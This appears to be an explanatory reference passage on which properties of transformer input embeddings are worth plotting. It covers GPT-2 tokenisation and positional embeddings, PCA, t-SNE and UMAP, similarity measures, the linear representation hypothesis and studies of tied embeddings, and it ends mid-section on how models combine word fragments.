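# Which properties of transformer input embeddings are worth visualising

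## What are the input vectors of a transformer, and how are they plotted?

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, and it is the design behind today's large language models. It can compute only with numbers, so it first replaces each piece of a text with a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model. Researchers plot the vectors to see how training has arranged them, for instance whether related words lie close together or whether the names of the months form a ring.

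### From text to vectors

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols that the model treats as single units. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is small and old by current standards but still commonly used for this kind of work. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) built its vocabulary with byte pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together. The resulting vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Frequent words have their own tokens, and rarer words are split into fragments. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an interactive diagram of GPT-2, gives the example "Data visualization empowers", which becomes the four tokens "Data", " visualization", " em" and "powers".

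The spaces in that list are part of the tokens. Radford and colleagues found that plain byte pair encoding wasted vocabulary slots on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they blocked merges between different categories of character but made an exception for the space. A word with a space before it is therefore a different token from the same word without one, and each has its own vector and its own dot in a plot.

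In Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, the tokenizer converts the text "Hello world" to two token IDs, 15496 and 995. Adding a space at the front changes the first ID to 18435, but the second stays the same because "world" already had a space before it.

Each number is the index of a row in the embedding matrix $E$, which has one row per token. In the smallest GPT-2 each row holds 768 values (1,600 in the largest). Row 15496 is the token embedding of "Hello". The model looks this row up, so "Hello" has the same token embedding in every sentence, and one can plot the whole matrix without running the model on any text. The smallest GPT-2's matrix holds about 39 million values. Even small newer models can have much larger matrices. The online tutorial chapter *Embeddings* gives the size of Qwen3.5-0.8B's as roughly 248,320 rows by 1,024 columns.

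The token embedding carries no information about where in the text the token stands, and attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, takes no account of order by itself. GPT-2 therefore has a second learned matrix $P$, with one row for each of the 1,024 places that a sequence can have. The vector that enters the first layer for the token $t_i$ at place $i$ is

$$x_i = E[t_i] + P[i].$$

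Positions are numbered from zero, so the two input vectors for "Hello world" are $E[15496] + P[0]$ and $E[995] + P[1]$. *Main forward pass for GPT-2* (thomwolf, 2019) shows the entire computation in nine lines of code, which look up the rows of $E$ and $P$, add them, apply dropout (which randomly zeroes some numbers during training only), run the result through each block of layers in turn and normalise at the end. Readers need to know whether a plot labelled "GPT-2 embeddings" shows the rows of $E$, the rows of $P$ or the sums.

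Many later models have no $P$. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) compares GPT-2 with LLaMA, Meta's model family, which uses rotary encoding. Inside each attention head, LLaMA rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. Its input vectors are therefore $x_i = E[t_i]$, and position affects the vectors only in later layers.

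Between $x_i$ and the first attention layer stands a normalisation layer. Radford and colleagues put one at the input of every sub-block of GPT-2 and one more after the last block. GPT-2's version takes a single vector, subtracts the mean $m$ of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $s$, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - m}{s} + b.$$

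Normalisation gives every vector the same length, $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ dimensions, before the gain and bias are applied. Attention therefore works with a rescaled copy of the $x_i$ shown in a plot. The model also keeps the unnormalised vector, because each sub-block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it.

At the output, the unembedding matrix turns the last vector $h$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. Some models use a separate matrix for this, but GPT-2 reuses $E$, so the score of token $j$ is the dot product $E[j] \cdot h$. This is called "tied embeddings", and Hugging Face lists it as the default setting. A plot of GPT-2's input embeddings is therefore also a plot of its output matrix, and either use may partly explain a pattern in it.

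### Flattening the vectors

A GPT-2 vector has at least 768 dimensions and a page has two, so most plots begin with a method that reduces the vectors to two dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest of the usual methods.

PCA starts from a table with one row per vector, $x_1$ to $x_n$. The first step is to centre the table: compute the average row $\mu$ and subtract it from every row. (This is a different operation from the subtraction in a normalisation layer, which averages over the coordinates of one vector. PCA averages over all the vectors, one coordinate at a time.) The second step finds the direction in which the centred vectors vary most, then the direction in which they vary most among those at right angles to it, and so on. In practice a program gets these directions from the covariance matrix

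$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{\top}.$$

Its eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are the directions, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along them. The third step projects. Each vector becomes a dot with the coordinates $v_1\cdot(x_i-\mu)$ and $v_2\cdot(x_i-\mu)$. The last step, which many published plots omit, is to report how much of the variance the picture has kept:

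$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_d}.$$

If a cloud of points has variances of 6, 3 and 1 along its three directions, a flat plot keeps 90% of the variance.

PCA has no settings to tune and gives the same picture every time, apart from a possible mirror image. Because it is linear, if the same vector separates "cat" from "cats" and "dog" from "dogs", the two pairs of dots are the same distance apart in the same direction. PCA cannot unroll a curved surface, and it ranks directions by variance alone, so the directions it plots may not be the ones a reader cares about.

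People vary this procedure, which changes the plot. Ning and colleagues skip the centring step so that the origin stays at the zero vector. When the average vector is long, the first axis of an uncentred plot mostly measures how far each point lies in that vector's direction. For many plots, they also scale every vector to length one first, because a few very long vectors would otherwise stretch the axes and squash the other points together.

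t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008, gives up on directions and tries to keep neighbours together. For each pair of vectors it computes a number $p_{ij}$ that is large when the two are close and falls away quickly with distance. How quickly depends on how crowded the surroundings are, and on a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point. It then places the dots on the page, computes a similar closeness $q_{ij}$ from their distances there, and moves them step by step to reduce

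$$\sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

A pair of points that is close in the original space but far apart on the page (large $p$, small $q$) adds a lot to this sum, while a pair that is far apart originally but close on the page adds very little. The groups in a t-SNE plot are therefore more reliable than the gaps between them.

UMAP, from Leland McInnes and colleagues in 2018, works on a similar idea with a graph. It links each vector to its nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. Distances on the page yield weights $v_{ij}$ of the same kind, and the method moves the dots to bring the two sets of weights into agreement by reducing

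$$\sum_{i \ne j} \left[ w_{ij}\log\frac{w_{ij}}{v_{ij}} + (1-w_{ij})\log\frac{1-w_{ij}}{1-v_{ij}} \right].$$

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. The user chooses the number of neighbours and how tightly the points may pack. Ning and colleagues prefer UMAP to t-SNE because they think it keeps more of the overall arrangement. They use PCA instead to see the shape that sequence positions form, since UMAP does not meaningfully preserve geometric shapes. In both t-SNE and UMAP, the axes have no meaning of their own, and a second run can give a different map.

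### Plots that need no projection

Several useful plots avoid the problem by calculating with all the coordinates first and drawing only the result.

A similarity heatmap shows how a set of vectors relate pair by pair. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites, and which ignores length. For the seven days of the week the heatmap is a grid of seven by seven coloured cells, and if adjacent days resemble each other, a bright band runs along the diagonal. Such a grid holds more than it might seem to: together with the lengths of the vectors, the full set of cosines fixes their arrangement completely, up to a rotation or reflection of the whole. The limit is size. All of GPT-2's tokens would need about 2.5 billion cells, so someone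 has to pick a subset, and also an order for the rows, because the bright band disappears if the days stand in alphabetical order.

A histogram of norms can cover the whole vocabulary in one chart, because each token contributes a single number, the length of its vector, $\lVert x\rVert = \sqrt{x_1^2+\dots+x_d^2}$. The histogram doesn't show direction, but it makes unusually long or short vectors easy to spot. Ning and colleagues drew charts of this kind for activations, the vectors that a model computes at later layers. They fed each token in the vocabularies of GPT-2 and LLaMA into the model on its own and plotted the average norm of its activations over the middle layers.

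A neighbour list, which is barely a plot, gives the ten or twenty tokens most similar to a chosen token. The list depends on the similarity measure, since cosine similarity ignores vector length while Euclidean distance and the dot product do not. Because the list uses every coordinate, it is a quick check on a projection. If two dots touch on the map but neither token is on the other's list, their closeness is an artefact of the projection.

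A single vector can also be drawn as a strip of coloured cells. Cho and colleagues do this in their embedding view, where clicking on the input shows the token's ID, its position and three strips, for the token embedding, the position embedding and their sum. The strips are a good way to teach the formula for $x_i$, but they are weak evidence about what a model has learned. Cho and colleagues describe the vector graphics in their overview as "illustrative symbols".

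### A model with two-dimensional embeddings

One can also train a transformer whose embeddings have only two numbers each, so that a scatter plot shows every vector exactly, without PCA. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) did this in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*.

The 12 tokens in the vocabulary are the integers from 0 to 10 and a plus sign. The task's only rule is that the token after a plus sign must be the most recent even number, so "5 3 8 7 +" is followed by 8. Everywhere else, any token may follow. The model has one layer with one attention head, handles eight positions at a time, and adds token and position embeddings as GPT-2 does. Mahajne and Moldwin trained it for 20,000 steps on 2,000 random sequences, which took 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop. Its error rate on the tokens after a plus sign fell from about 90% to nearly zero.

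In the plot of the token embeddings, the six even numbers are spread out at the top, the five odd numbers are clustered in the centre, and the plus sign is far from both groups. This fits the task, which requires the model to output particular even numbers and therefore to distinguish 4 from 6. The model never has to retrieve an odd number, and 3 and 7 have the same effect on what comes next, so training did little to separate them. The position embeddings run in order from position 0 at the bottom to position 7 at the top.

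Adding each of the 12 token embeddings to each of the 8 position embeddings gives 96 possible input vectors. Each token appears in the plot as eight points, one for each position, arranged vertically like the rungs of a ladder. Because the position embeddings cover a smaller range than the token embeddings, the three groups of tokens are visible from a distance, and the ladder is visible up close within each token's points. If the position embeddings covered the larger range, the groups would overlap.

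The plus sign moved away from the numbers within the first few thousand steps. Even and odd numbers separated clearly between steps 5,000 and 10,000, and the ladder straightened gradually over the whole run.

Because every later step also takes place in two dimensions, Mahajne and Moldwin can follow a sequence through to the answer. Their example, "4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +", uses 8 of the 96 points, and the correct next token is 6. Attention turns the final plus sign's vector into a query and the vector at each position into a key, then gives the most weight to the positions whose keys have the largest dot products with the query. Even numbers score higher than odd ones here, and later positions score higher than earlier ones, so the 6 at position 4 gets the highest score. Attention then adds a vector computed from that 6 to the plus sign's vector, and the sum lands in the region of the plane where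 the output layers predict 6. The groups and the ladder in the input plot both contribute to this prediction.

The example is a limited guide to larger models. Mahajne and Moldwin analysed a single model trained from one random seed, and they note that other seeds might produce other layouts. Unlike GPT-2, the model also has no normalisation layer. GPT-2's kind of normalisation would collapse all 96 points onto two, because subtracting the mean of a vector's two coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation leaves either (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

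The greater difference is in the number of dimensions. The LLaMA model that Ning and colleagues studied has 4,096 numbers in each vector, and a flat PCA plot shows two directions and drops the other 4,094. If the variance were spread evenly over all of them, the plot would keep about 0.05% of it. Real embeddings are less even, so the true share is higher, but it varies, and readers can know it only if the plot reports it. A flat plot also distorts distances. In 4,096 dimensions, 4,097 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a page only three can, so a plot of many unrelated tokens has to show some of them as closer than others. In their plots of sequence position, Ning and colleagues keep six components and draw all fifteen pairs, which for LLaMA still leaves out 4,090 directions.

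## What makes a property worth plotting?

An embedding matrix with 768 columns contains many patterns, and most of them are little help in understanding how the model works. Five tests help identify the useful ones. The list is this reference's synthesis of arguments that different researchers make separately.

1. Later layers can read the property.
2. It is stronger than the same property in shuffled or random data.
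3. It survives a change of method, random seed and model.
4. It predicts what the model does, or changing it changes what the model does.
5. A plot shows it better than a single number would.

The first four concern whether the pattern means anything. A property that fails only the fifth may be real and important, but a sentence or a table is enough to report it.

### Can later layers read it?

GPT-2's normalisation layers subtract the mean of a vector's coordinates. Adding the same number $c$ to every coordinate raises that mean by $c$, so the subtraction cancels the change. With $\mathbf{1}$ for the vector of all ones,

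$$\mathrm{LN}(x + c\,\mathbf{1}) = \mathrm{LN}(x).$$

Neither the attention heads nor the unembedding can detect the difference.

Now suppose someone adds a different, very large $c$ to each row of the input matrix, leaving the output matrix alone. The tokens spread out along a line, PCA picks the all-ones direction as its first axis, and the plot can truthfully report that it keeps 99% of the variance. The model's predictions are exactly what they were before. (LLaMA's normalisation does not subtract the mean, so its layers can read this direction.)

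A direction with very little variance can also matter a lot, because its effect depends on the weights that later layers apply to it. Suppose the vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, so that the second holds about 0.01% of the variance. If a later layer gives the first a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 50, a typical difference along the second moves the layer's output by 5, and the first contributes nothing. If that output is a token's score, an increase of 5 multiplies the token's odds by about 148. The share of variance reported with a PCA plot therefore measures how faithfully the plot represents the cloud of points, not which directions the model relies on.

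Yao, Li and Liu (2026) add in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that whether an angle or a length is meaningful depends on where in the model the vector is read. In an ordinary attention head, stretching the queries along one direction and shrinking the keys along it to compensate can change the angles between keys without changing the function the model computes. That particular change does not affect the input embeddings, which is a point in favour of plotting them.

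### Directions and superposition

After normalisation, a sub-block first multiplies the vector by weight matrices, which means taking its dot products with fixed vectors. Each dot product measures how far the vector extends in one direction, so directions are an obvious thing to plot. The linear representation hypothesis is the stronger claim that models store features of their input as directions.

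*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three versions of the hypothesis. In the first, the differences "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king" lie along a common line. In the second, a linear probe can measure the concept. In the third, adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts.

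A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles, and a language model presumably needs more features than that. Superposition is the proposed answer: the model uses more directions than it has dimensions and accepts some overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from Anthropic, demonstrated this in very small networks. A matrix $W$ squeezes a list of features $f$ into a shorter vector, and the network then tries to recover the list:

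$$x = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reads the overlap off the product $W^{\top}W$, whose off-diagonal entries record how much each feature interferes with each other one.

For example, suppose three features are represented in two dimensions by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a dot product of −0.5, and let $b$ be zero. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the recovery is perfect. If the first two are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and both features are recovered at half strength. The scheme therefore works when few features are active at once. In the Anthropic experiments, networks whose features were usually active represented only the two most important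 ones, each in its own dimension. As the features became sparser, the networks represented more of them. These were small networks with artificial features, and the paper claims only that the same may happen in practice.

If token embeddings store features in superposition, a plot of one raw coordinate will usually show a mixture of features. A projection onto a direction with a known meaning is a better choice, though it will still include faint traces of other features whose directions overlap with that one.

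The main objection is that some features need more than one dimension. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. It lists counterexamples to the strong form, including circles for weekdays and months and spirals for numbers. These don't refute the weak form, but almost nothing could, since its defenders can always say that a failed case was not one of the "some".

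I think the objection (if one grants the counterexamples) changes what to draw more than whether to draw.

The weekdays form a circle, so they need a plot of the plane containing it. On a single axis, days on opposite sides of the circle could overlap. Yao and colleagues point out that this plane, a two-dimensional subspace, is still a linear object. Concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", are also awkward to plot on a single axis. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent such a concept as a vector with a length and a direction, and a set of categories as a polytope, which generalises a polygon to any number of dimensions.

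### Which vectors count as similar?

Heatmaps, neighbour lists and t-SNE maps all depend on a measure of similarity, and the usual measures can disagree even on simple data. For the query $q = (1, 0)$, the dot product and cosine similarity both rank $a = (3, 1)$ as more similar than $b = (0.9, 0.5)$, but Euclidean distance ranks $b$ as closer.

| Measure | $q$ and $a$ | $q$ and $b$ | More similar to $q$ |
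|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 2.24 | 0.51 | $b$ |
| Dot product | 3 | 0.9 | $a$ |
| Cosine | 0.95 | 0.87 | $a$ |

Vector $b$ is much closer to $q$ by distance, because $a$ is long and its tip is far from $q$. But $a$ points more nearly in the direction of $q$, so it has the higher cosine, and its length also helps give it the higher dot product. Cosine and dot product can disagree as well. A third candidate, $(5, 5)$, has the highest dot product with $q$ of the three, at 5, but the lowest cosine, at 0.71.

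The identity that connects the measures is

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\,x\cdot y.$$

If all the vectors have the same length, the first two terms are constant and the three measures give the same ranking. The choice of measure therefore matters most for tokens whose vectors are unusually long or short. According to the introductory post *LLM Basics*, most token vectors in Meta's small model OPT-125m have roughly the same length, but a tail of them do not.

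For tied embeddings in their output role, the dot product is the natural measure, since the model scores a token by $E[j] \cdot h$. The token with the highest score need not be the one nearest to $h$. For the input role, there is a good argument for using cosine, because normalisation removes the effect of a vector's length on the layers that follow. The argument is weaker for GPT-2, which adds the position embedding before normalising, so a longer token embedding pulls the direction of the sum further towards its own. Euclidean distance matches neither operation, though it is a common default in plotting software. Subtracting the average vector first changes the cosines, so a plot's caption should state whether this was done.

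### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues raise a deeper problem with all three measures. The model's predictions depend only on the scores $\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)$, where $\gamma(y)$ is the unembedding vector of token $y$ and $\lambda(x)$ is the model's last vector after processing the text $x$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves every score unchanged.

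The angles between token vectors can change without affecting the scores. Suppose two tokens have the vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are at right angles, and their scores are their dot products with $\lambda = (3, 1)$, which are 4 and 2. Doubling the first coordinate of the token vectors gives $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, and halving the first coordinate of $\lambda$ gives $(1.5, 1)$. The scores are still 4 and 2, but the cosine between the tokens has gone from 0 to 0.6. Training on predictions alone therefore does not favour either cosine.

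Park and colleagues settle the matter with an assumption about meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely: English or French, and male or female, give the four words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be in both target languages. A causal inner product is one that puts separable concepts at right angles. To find one, Park and colleagues assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept says little about its value on a separable one. This leads to a family of solutions, from which they take the simplest:

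$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v.$$

They say they have no principle for picking this member of the family, but it does solve the problem above, because the covariance changes along with the vectors. If the original covariance was the identity matrix, doubling the first coordinate gives a diagonal covariance with entries 4 and 1, and the inner product of $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$ is $4/4 - 1 = 0$ again. The formula is equivalent to rescaling the space so that the vocabulary has equal variance in every direction (whitening), then taking an ordinary dot product.

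Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, defining each by pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". For all but one concept, the relation between a thing and its part, the differences within these pairs lined up with the concept's average direction much better than the differences within 100,000 random pairs did. The directions for most pairs of concepts were also nearly at right angles.

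The method works only for concepts that have two values and pairs of single tokens that differ only in that concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example of a concept without such pairs. The theory also covers only the last layer. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, so one can compute the same quantity for the input embeddings, but the derivation doesn't show that the first attention layer uses that geometry.

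### Is it stronger than chance?

Near-right angles are weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated the later work on categories, which also uses whitening, on cases where the method should have failed. Words for joy scattered around zero on an axis for sadness, though one would expect opposites to fall on the negative side. Nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", looked much like the animal categories, as did real categories plotted with a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

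Cosines between whitened vocabulary vectors are near zero because whitening pushes the vectors towards right angles with one another, and high-dimensional vectors are close to right angles anyway. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.036 for the smallest GPT-2, so noise should also produce a heatmap full of values near zero.

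This criticism is a reason for caution about the bright blocks in Park and colleagues' heatmap, where related concepts have large inner products. French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, for example, both subtract a French word's vector. If the French words are the same, the two directions would have a cosine of about 0.5 even if every word's vector were random. The criticism does not apply to the alignment result, which Park and colleagues had already compared with random word pairs.

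The baseline should keep everything except the property in question. Random vectors make a poor baseline because real embeddings are not evenly spread. Shuffling the labels is often better, since it leaves the points in place and breaks only their link to meaning. Projections need a similar check because they can produce shapes that are not in the embeddings.

### Does it survive a change of method, seed or model?

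Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce embeddings with different orientations, so coordinate 41 in one need not match coordinate 41 in the other. Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the changes they survive. Cosines, nearest neighbours and the plane of a PCA plot survive rotation and uniform rescaling. Lengths and distances survive rotation but not rescaling. Very few properties survive every invertible linear change, but one that does is the number of dimensions that the centred vectors span.

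They accept the obvious reply that a trained model is a real object and its geometry is a fact about it. But a claim about anything more general than that one run needs evidence from other seeds and runs.

The data and the labels also matter. According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe, a set of word vectors from before transformers, reportedly solved 75% of analogies on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one. They also describe a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for whether the piece was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. A scatter plot coloured by black and white might have wrongly suggested that the model had no linear record of the board, so an empty-looking plot can mean that the researcher picked the wrong labels.

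### Does it affect what the model does?

Lee and colleagues distinguish between how a representation forms and how it is used. A probe that reads a property off a vector shows that the vector contains that information. An intervention can show that later computation depends on it, by changing the property and checking that the output changes to match.

Park and colleagues did this at the last layer of LLaMA-2. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". As they added more of the male-to-female vector, "queen" became the most likely word and "king" dropped out of the top five. In a related test, adding the same vector did not change the model's choice between "king" and "King".

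This test is less independent of their alignment result than it seems. At the last layer, the change in the log-odds of "queen" over "king" equals the size of the push times $\langle \bar\gamma, \gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\rangle_C$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the concept's direction. That inner product is essentially the quantity in their alignment plots. Editing an input embedding is a harder test, because the effect has to pass through every layer and no such formula guarantees the result.

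### Would a number do?

A plot is worthwhile when the arrangement or the exceptions matter. For example, an average of the embedding lengths in OPT-125m would hide the tail. The heatmap of 27 concepts shows that capitalisation overlaps with most of the language pairs but not with French-to-Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules. An average over the grid would hide this too. But a sentence is enough for a finding such as ten components holding 95% of the variance.

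### A worked case: multiplication modulo 165

*Multiplication Beyond Groups*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Chen, Hasan and colleagues, shows how plots and measurements can complement each other. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to multiply whole numbers modulo 165, keeping only the remainder after division by 165. Each number from 0 to 164 has a token embedding with 128 values.

Some of these multiplications lose information. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both give 12, so one cannot tell from the 12 which number was multiplied by 3. Chen and colleagues therefore sorted the numbers by their greatest common divisor with 165 into eight classes, within which multiplication can be undone. They proposed that the model organises its embeddings by these classes and represents the numbers inside each one with waves.

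A three-dimensional PCA plot of the embeddings shows the classes in separate regions with repeated curves. Chen and colleagues describe the plot as "qualitative visualization rather than primary evidence". They base their claims on a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different frequencies and measures the energy in each. The result was hard to interpret with the tokens in their original order, but a few frequencies stood out after the researchers reordered each class by its multiplicative structure.

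In the largest class, 8 of the 79 frequencies held 97.0% of the energy, compared with about 10% if the energy were spread evenly. The evidence from the smaller classes is weaker. In one of them, 4 of 7 frequencies held 99.1% of the energy, but their even share would already be 57%. Chen and colleagues also compared each class with same-sized random sets of numbers, and the classes needed substantially fewer PCA components to explain 95% of the variance.

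When the analysis was repeated with ten seeds for each of four moduli, the whole embedding matrix, which has 128 dimensions, needed between 7 and 14 components to capture 95% of its variance. The dominant frequencies differed from seed to seed, but the division into classes remained. A plot of one run's frequencies would therefore be a poor guide to other runs, but a plot of its class structure would still apply to them.

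They used the frequencies from the embeddings to predict the model's output scores, and the predictions explained between 71.2% and 99.4% of the variance, depending on the class. They call their evidence "only correlational" because they did not test whether removing or altering the waves made the model multiply wrongly.

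## At what point in the model should the input be read?

Besides the input matrix $E$ and the unembedding, a token's vector can be read from the activations after the first few layers, which already contain some information from neighbouring tokens, or inside a particular attention head, after the head has applied its query and key weights. Closeness between vectors means something different in each case.

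| Vectors plotted | What it means if tokens $a$ and $b$ are close |
|---|---|
| Rows of the input matrix | The first layer receives nearly the same vector for both |
| Rows of the unembedding | The model gives both nearly the same score in any context |
| Activations after a few layers | The two are alike once nearby tokens have had their effect |
| Query of $a$, key of $b$ | One attention head gives $b$ a lot of weight when processing $a$ |

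In a tied model such as GPT-2, the first two rows of the table describe the same vectors, so it is not obvious which of the two meanings a plot of them reflects.

### What a tied matrix shows

*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares tied models with similar models that have separate input and output matrices. The closest match is between two versions of OLMo-1B that share a core architecture. The February 2024 version has tied embeddings and the July 2024 version doesn't, though the training data also changed somewhat.

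Because the orientations differ between runs, the average cosine between a token's vector in the tied matrix and its vector in either untied matrix is close to zero. Lopardo and colleagues therefore aligned the matrices first. With an untied matrix $X$ and the tied matrix $Y$, they found the rotation (or reflection) $Q$ that minimises

$$\lVert XQ - Y\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q^{\top}Q = I,$$

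and then averaged the cosines between matching rows. They repeated this with an unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch the space. A second pair of models was GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is tied, and Pythia-2.8B, which is not.

| Average cosine after alignment | OLMo, rotation | OLMo, linear | GPT-Neo and Pythia, rotation | GPT-Neo and Pythia, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied matrix and untied output | 0.669 | 0.719 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
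| Tied matrix and untied input | 0.420 | 0.525 | 0.376 | 0.507 |
| Untied input and untied output | 0.440 | 0.574 | 0.456 | 0.518 |

The tied matrix is closer to the output matrix in every column. Fitting a rotation produces some similarity even between random matrices, but at OLMo's size (about 50,000 by 2,048) the score would be only about 0.17.

Neighbour lists can be compared without aligning the matrices, and for OLMo they support the same conclusion. On average, a token in the tied matrix shares 73% of its ten nearest neighbours with the untied output matrix and 50% with the untied input matrix. For the Qwen3 family the figures are 71% and 37%, although the tied model has half as many parameters as the untied one. The gap is much smaller for GPT-Neo and Pythia, at 41% and 37%. Pythia's own input and output matrices share 61% of their neighbours, so in that pair the neighbours depend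 more on the model than on which matrix is used.

Why would the output role dominate? Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would affect the prediction error. If $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$, $y_j$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest, and $h$ is the model's last vector, then the gradient for row $j$ of the unembedding is

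$$(p_j - y_j)\,h.$$

Every row of the output embedding matrix gets a gradient from every prediction, including the rows of under-trained tokens that never occur in the text. A row of the input embedding matrix gets a gradient only when its token occurs, and that gradient has to pass back through all the layers.

Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and found that about 70% of the embedding gradient, measured by norm, came from the output side over the first 1,000 steps. Similarly, in the untied OLMo, the input vectors moved much less than the output vectors. By step 20,000, the input vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with their starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output vectors.

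Lopardo and colleagues then tried to change the outcome by multiplying the input gradients by five. After 10,000 steps, the tied matrix's similarity to the untied input matrix was 0.222 instead of 0.216, and to the untied output matrix 0.369 instead of 0.384. They take this as causal evidence for their explanation. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are small, and with one run per setting we can't tell how much the numbers vary between seeds. If nothing else changed, multiplying the input gradients by five would also turn a 30:70 split between input and output gradients into roughly 68:32, yet the matrix remained much closer to the output, so gradient size is probably not the whole explanation.

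The resemblance doesn't depend on this experiment, and it affects how to read a plot of a tied matrix. A cluster in such a plot probably contains tokens that the model predicts in similar contexts, but those tokens don't necessarily have similar effects on what follows. For example, " a" and " an" come after many of the same phrases, so output training should push them close together, even though as inputs they call for different next words. The plot still shows the vectors that the first layer receives, but their arrangement comes largely from their use in predicting the output.

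Many published plots show GPT-2's tied matrix, but Lopardo and colleagues did not test GPT-2. An untied model such as Pythia or Llama 3 is a better choice for a question about inputs alone.

### Do the inputs need to carry meaning?

Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, goes further and argues that meaning isn't a property of the input embeddings at all. He trained small models, of 0.2 to 0.5 billion parameters, whose input vectors were made from pictures of the tokens. He drew each token in a standard font, resized the drawing to 32 by 32 pixels, and flattened it into a list of 1,024 numbers. He then applied PCA, scaled the resulting vectors to length one, and froze them, so that training changed only the rest of the model. For comparison, he trained matching models with ordinary, trainable embeddings.

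The frozen models learned to produce coherent text, and the error curves for the 0.5-billion-parameter pair were nearly identical. Even a model whose pictures were random black and white pixels learned, though 5 to 10 times more slowly.

This is good evidence that a transformer can work without meaningful input vectors. As long as each token has a distinct vector, later layers can learn how to use it. The random-pixel model is the cleaner test, since pictures of related words such as "walk" and "walks" partly resemble each other.

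Bochkov's stronger claim is that trainable embeddings hinder reasoning because one layer has to learn both the form and the meaning of tokens. He bases this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which a frozen model scored 22.29% and its trainable counterpart 11.37%. But MMLU questions have four options, so both models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The gap may reflect whether a model produces a valid answer more than how well it reasons. It is also inconsistent across frozen models. Another one, trained on the same two languages but with a different vocabulary, scored below the trainable model on 18 of the 20 subjects Bochkov lists.

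His own t-SNE plots also count against the claim that trained embeddings hold no meaning. In the trained embeddings of another model, Mistral Nemo, numbers, professions and animals tend to lie near others of their kind. The frozen vectors instead cluster by token length, because squeezing a long word into a square makes a denser picture. So the experiment shows only that input vectors don't need to hold meaning. A shapeless input plot doesn't show that the model lacks a concept, because the concept may first appear a few layers later.

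### After the first few layers

Some words have no row in the input matrix to plot. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues give the example of "unhappiness" in *From Tokens to Words* (2024), which a tokenizer may split into "un", "h" and "appiness". They argue that a model combines a word's fragments at the last one, and that the set of words it can recognise, its "inner lexicon", is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary.

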